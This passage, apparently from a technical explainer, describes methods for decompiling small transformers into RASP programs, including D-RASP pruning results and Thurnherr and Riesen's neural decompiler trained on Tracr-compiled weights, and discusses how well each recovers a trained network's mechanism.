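The translation gives each route through the network its own variable. After one attention head, for example, one variable holds the average of the letters' one-hot codes and another holds the average of the position codes. The head's scores split into four parts, one for each way of pairing the receiving token's letter or position with the attended token's letter or position. The program has the same outputs as the network, provided a fixed linear step can replace each layer normalisation.

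This program can be very large, so Huang and colleagues prune it. They train a gate for each connection to remove as many as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original's. A learned constant replaces each removed signal. They prune whole groups of routes first so that they don't have to write out every line. Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "select the position with the same letter".

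For finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer network translated into 56 lines and a four-layer network into more than 16 million. Both shrank to the same three steps:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

With no selector, the first line averages all the letters equally, so `a1` holds the share of each letter. The second line uses those shares as scores, and the letter with the largest share gets the highest probability.

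Huang and colleagues trained their networks from random weights on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted decompiling as a success if the program gave the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The table covers the network that handled long inputs best for each task:

| Type of task | Worked on long inputs | Decompiled | Examples of failure |
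|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 of 8 | None |
| Algorithmic | No | 0 of 3 | Parity, addition, copying with repeated letters |
| Formal language | Yes | 9 of 14 | Brackets nested up to three deep; repetitions of "abab" |
| Formal language | No | 0 of 3 | Strings of even length with an even number of 1s |

The pattern suggests that networks which work on longer inputs often run short programs, but a network may run one even if the method fails to decompile it. The method failed for brackets nested up to three deep but succeeded for two, four and twelve, and depth three alone is unlikely to need a complicated algorithm. At depth three, the linear replacement for normalisation failed, a problem that a compiled model trained without normalisation would avoid. The method would still need extending for the letter counter, because it assumes that positions cannot attend to later ones.

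Following a program through training may also be difficult. Huang and colleagues could not decompile most of the checkpoints they saved before the end of training, including one that correctly copied 99.9% of strings of training length. When they required programs to match the network only on inputs of training length, they could decompile three of six networks that they could not decompile before. A compiled model starts with a short program, so its early checkpoints might be easier to decompile, but nobody has tested this.

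### Comparing the recovered program with the source

A comparison should begin by decompiling the compiled model before any further training. In the fraction program, the feed-forward layer marks the a's, but a matrix could do this instead because the letters have one-hot codes. Simplification could therefore remove the marking step even without training, and comparing the decompiled trained model with the original source code would wrongly suggest that training had removed it.

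With that baseline, the routes in D-RASP could show whether the head still reads the feed-forward layer or now reads the letters directly. A network that combined both would keep both routes before simplification. The routes would therefore distinguish the compiled, compressed and bypassed versions of `is_a` by their structure.

The recovered program does not depend on which head performs a step, so a selector that moves to another head may not look like a new algorithm. Ten networks trained from different random weights to find the most frequent letter gave seven different pruned circuits but the same program. Results were less consistent on other tasks. For example, seven networks trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats gave four different programs when decompiled.

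Sorting illustrates how a different method might replace the compiled one. Lindner and colleagues' compiled program moves each number to a target position, whereas the program Huang and colleagues recovered outputs one number at a time, each the smallest number larger than the last. The tasks present the output differently, so neither network could simply replace the other, but the example shows that decompiling can reveal a different method and not just different wiring.

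A 90% match can hide a change in rare cases. Only 1.8% of random six-letter strings of a, b and n contain five or six a's, so a recovered program could be wrong about all of them and still pass. The source, the recovered program and the trained network are therefore worth comparing separately for each number of a's. Interpretation still takes human work, because library operations replaced only 34% of the selectors and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs.

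### Decompilers that read raw weights

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a separate transformer to translate weights directly into code. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each with Tracr. The decompiler receives each weight matrix as one token, together with the matrix's shape and place in the network, and writes the program piece by piece.

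On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its outputs matched the source exactly and 73% computed the same function. In one pair that differed only in wording, one program took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero, which gives the same result because counts are never negative. But about 60% of the programs in a sample of the data computed the same function as at least one other program, so matching a function may be much easier than recovering how the network computes it.

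D-RASP decompiling works from a network's actual computation, whereas this decompiler relies on patterns in how Tracr sets weights. Further training could easily break those patterns. For example, doubling a head's queries and halving its keys leaves the program intact but produces weights that Tracr would never generate. The decompiler might also return the old code for a network that now gives wrong answers, because a change of 0.1 to one weight can unbalance a saturated selector while nearly every weight still looks like the original program.

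Thurnherr and Riesen did not test their decompiler on weights that had been trained further. They caution that compiled weights are sparse while weights from gradient descent are dense, and suggest adapting the decompiler to compressed Tracr models. Baker had already trained decompilers on such models, and the decompilers' accuracy fell as training determined more of the weights. Training a decompiler to track mechanism drift would require compiled models that had been trained further, each labelled with the program it now runs. Producing those labels would already require interventions or decompiling from the computation.
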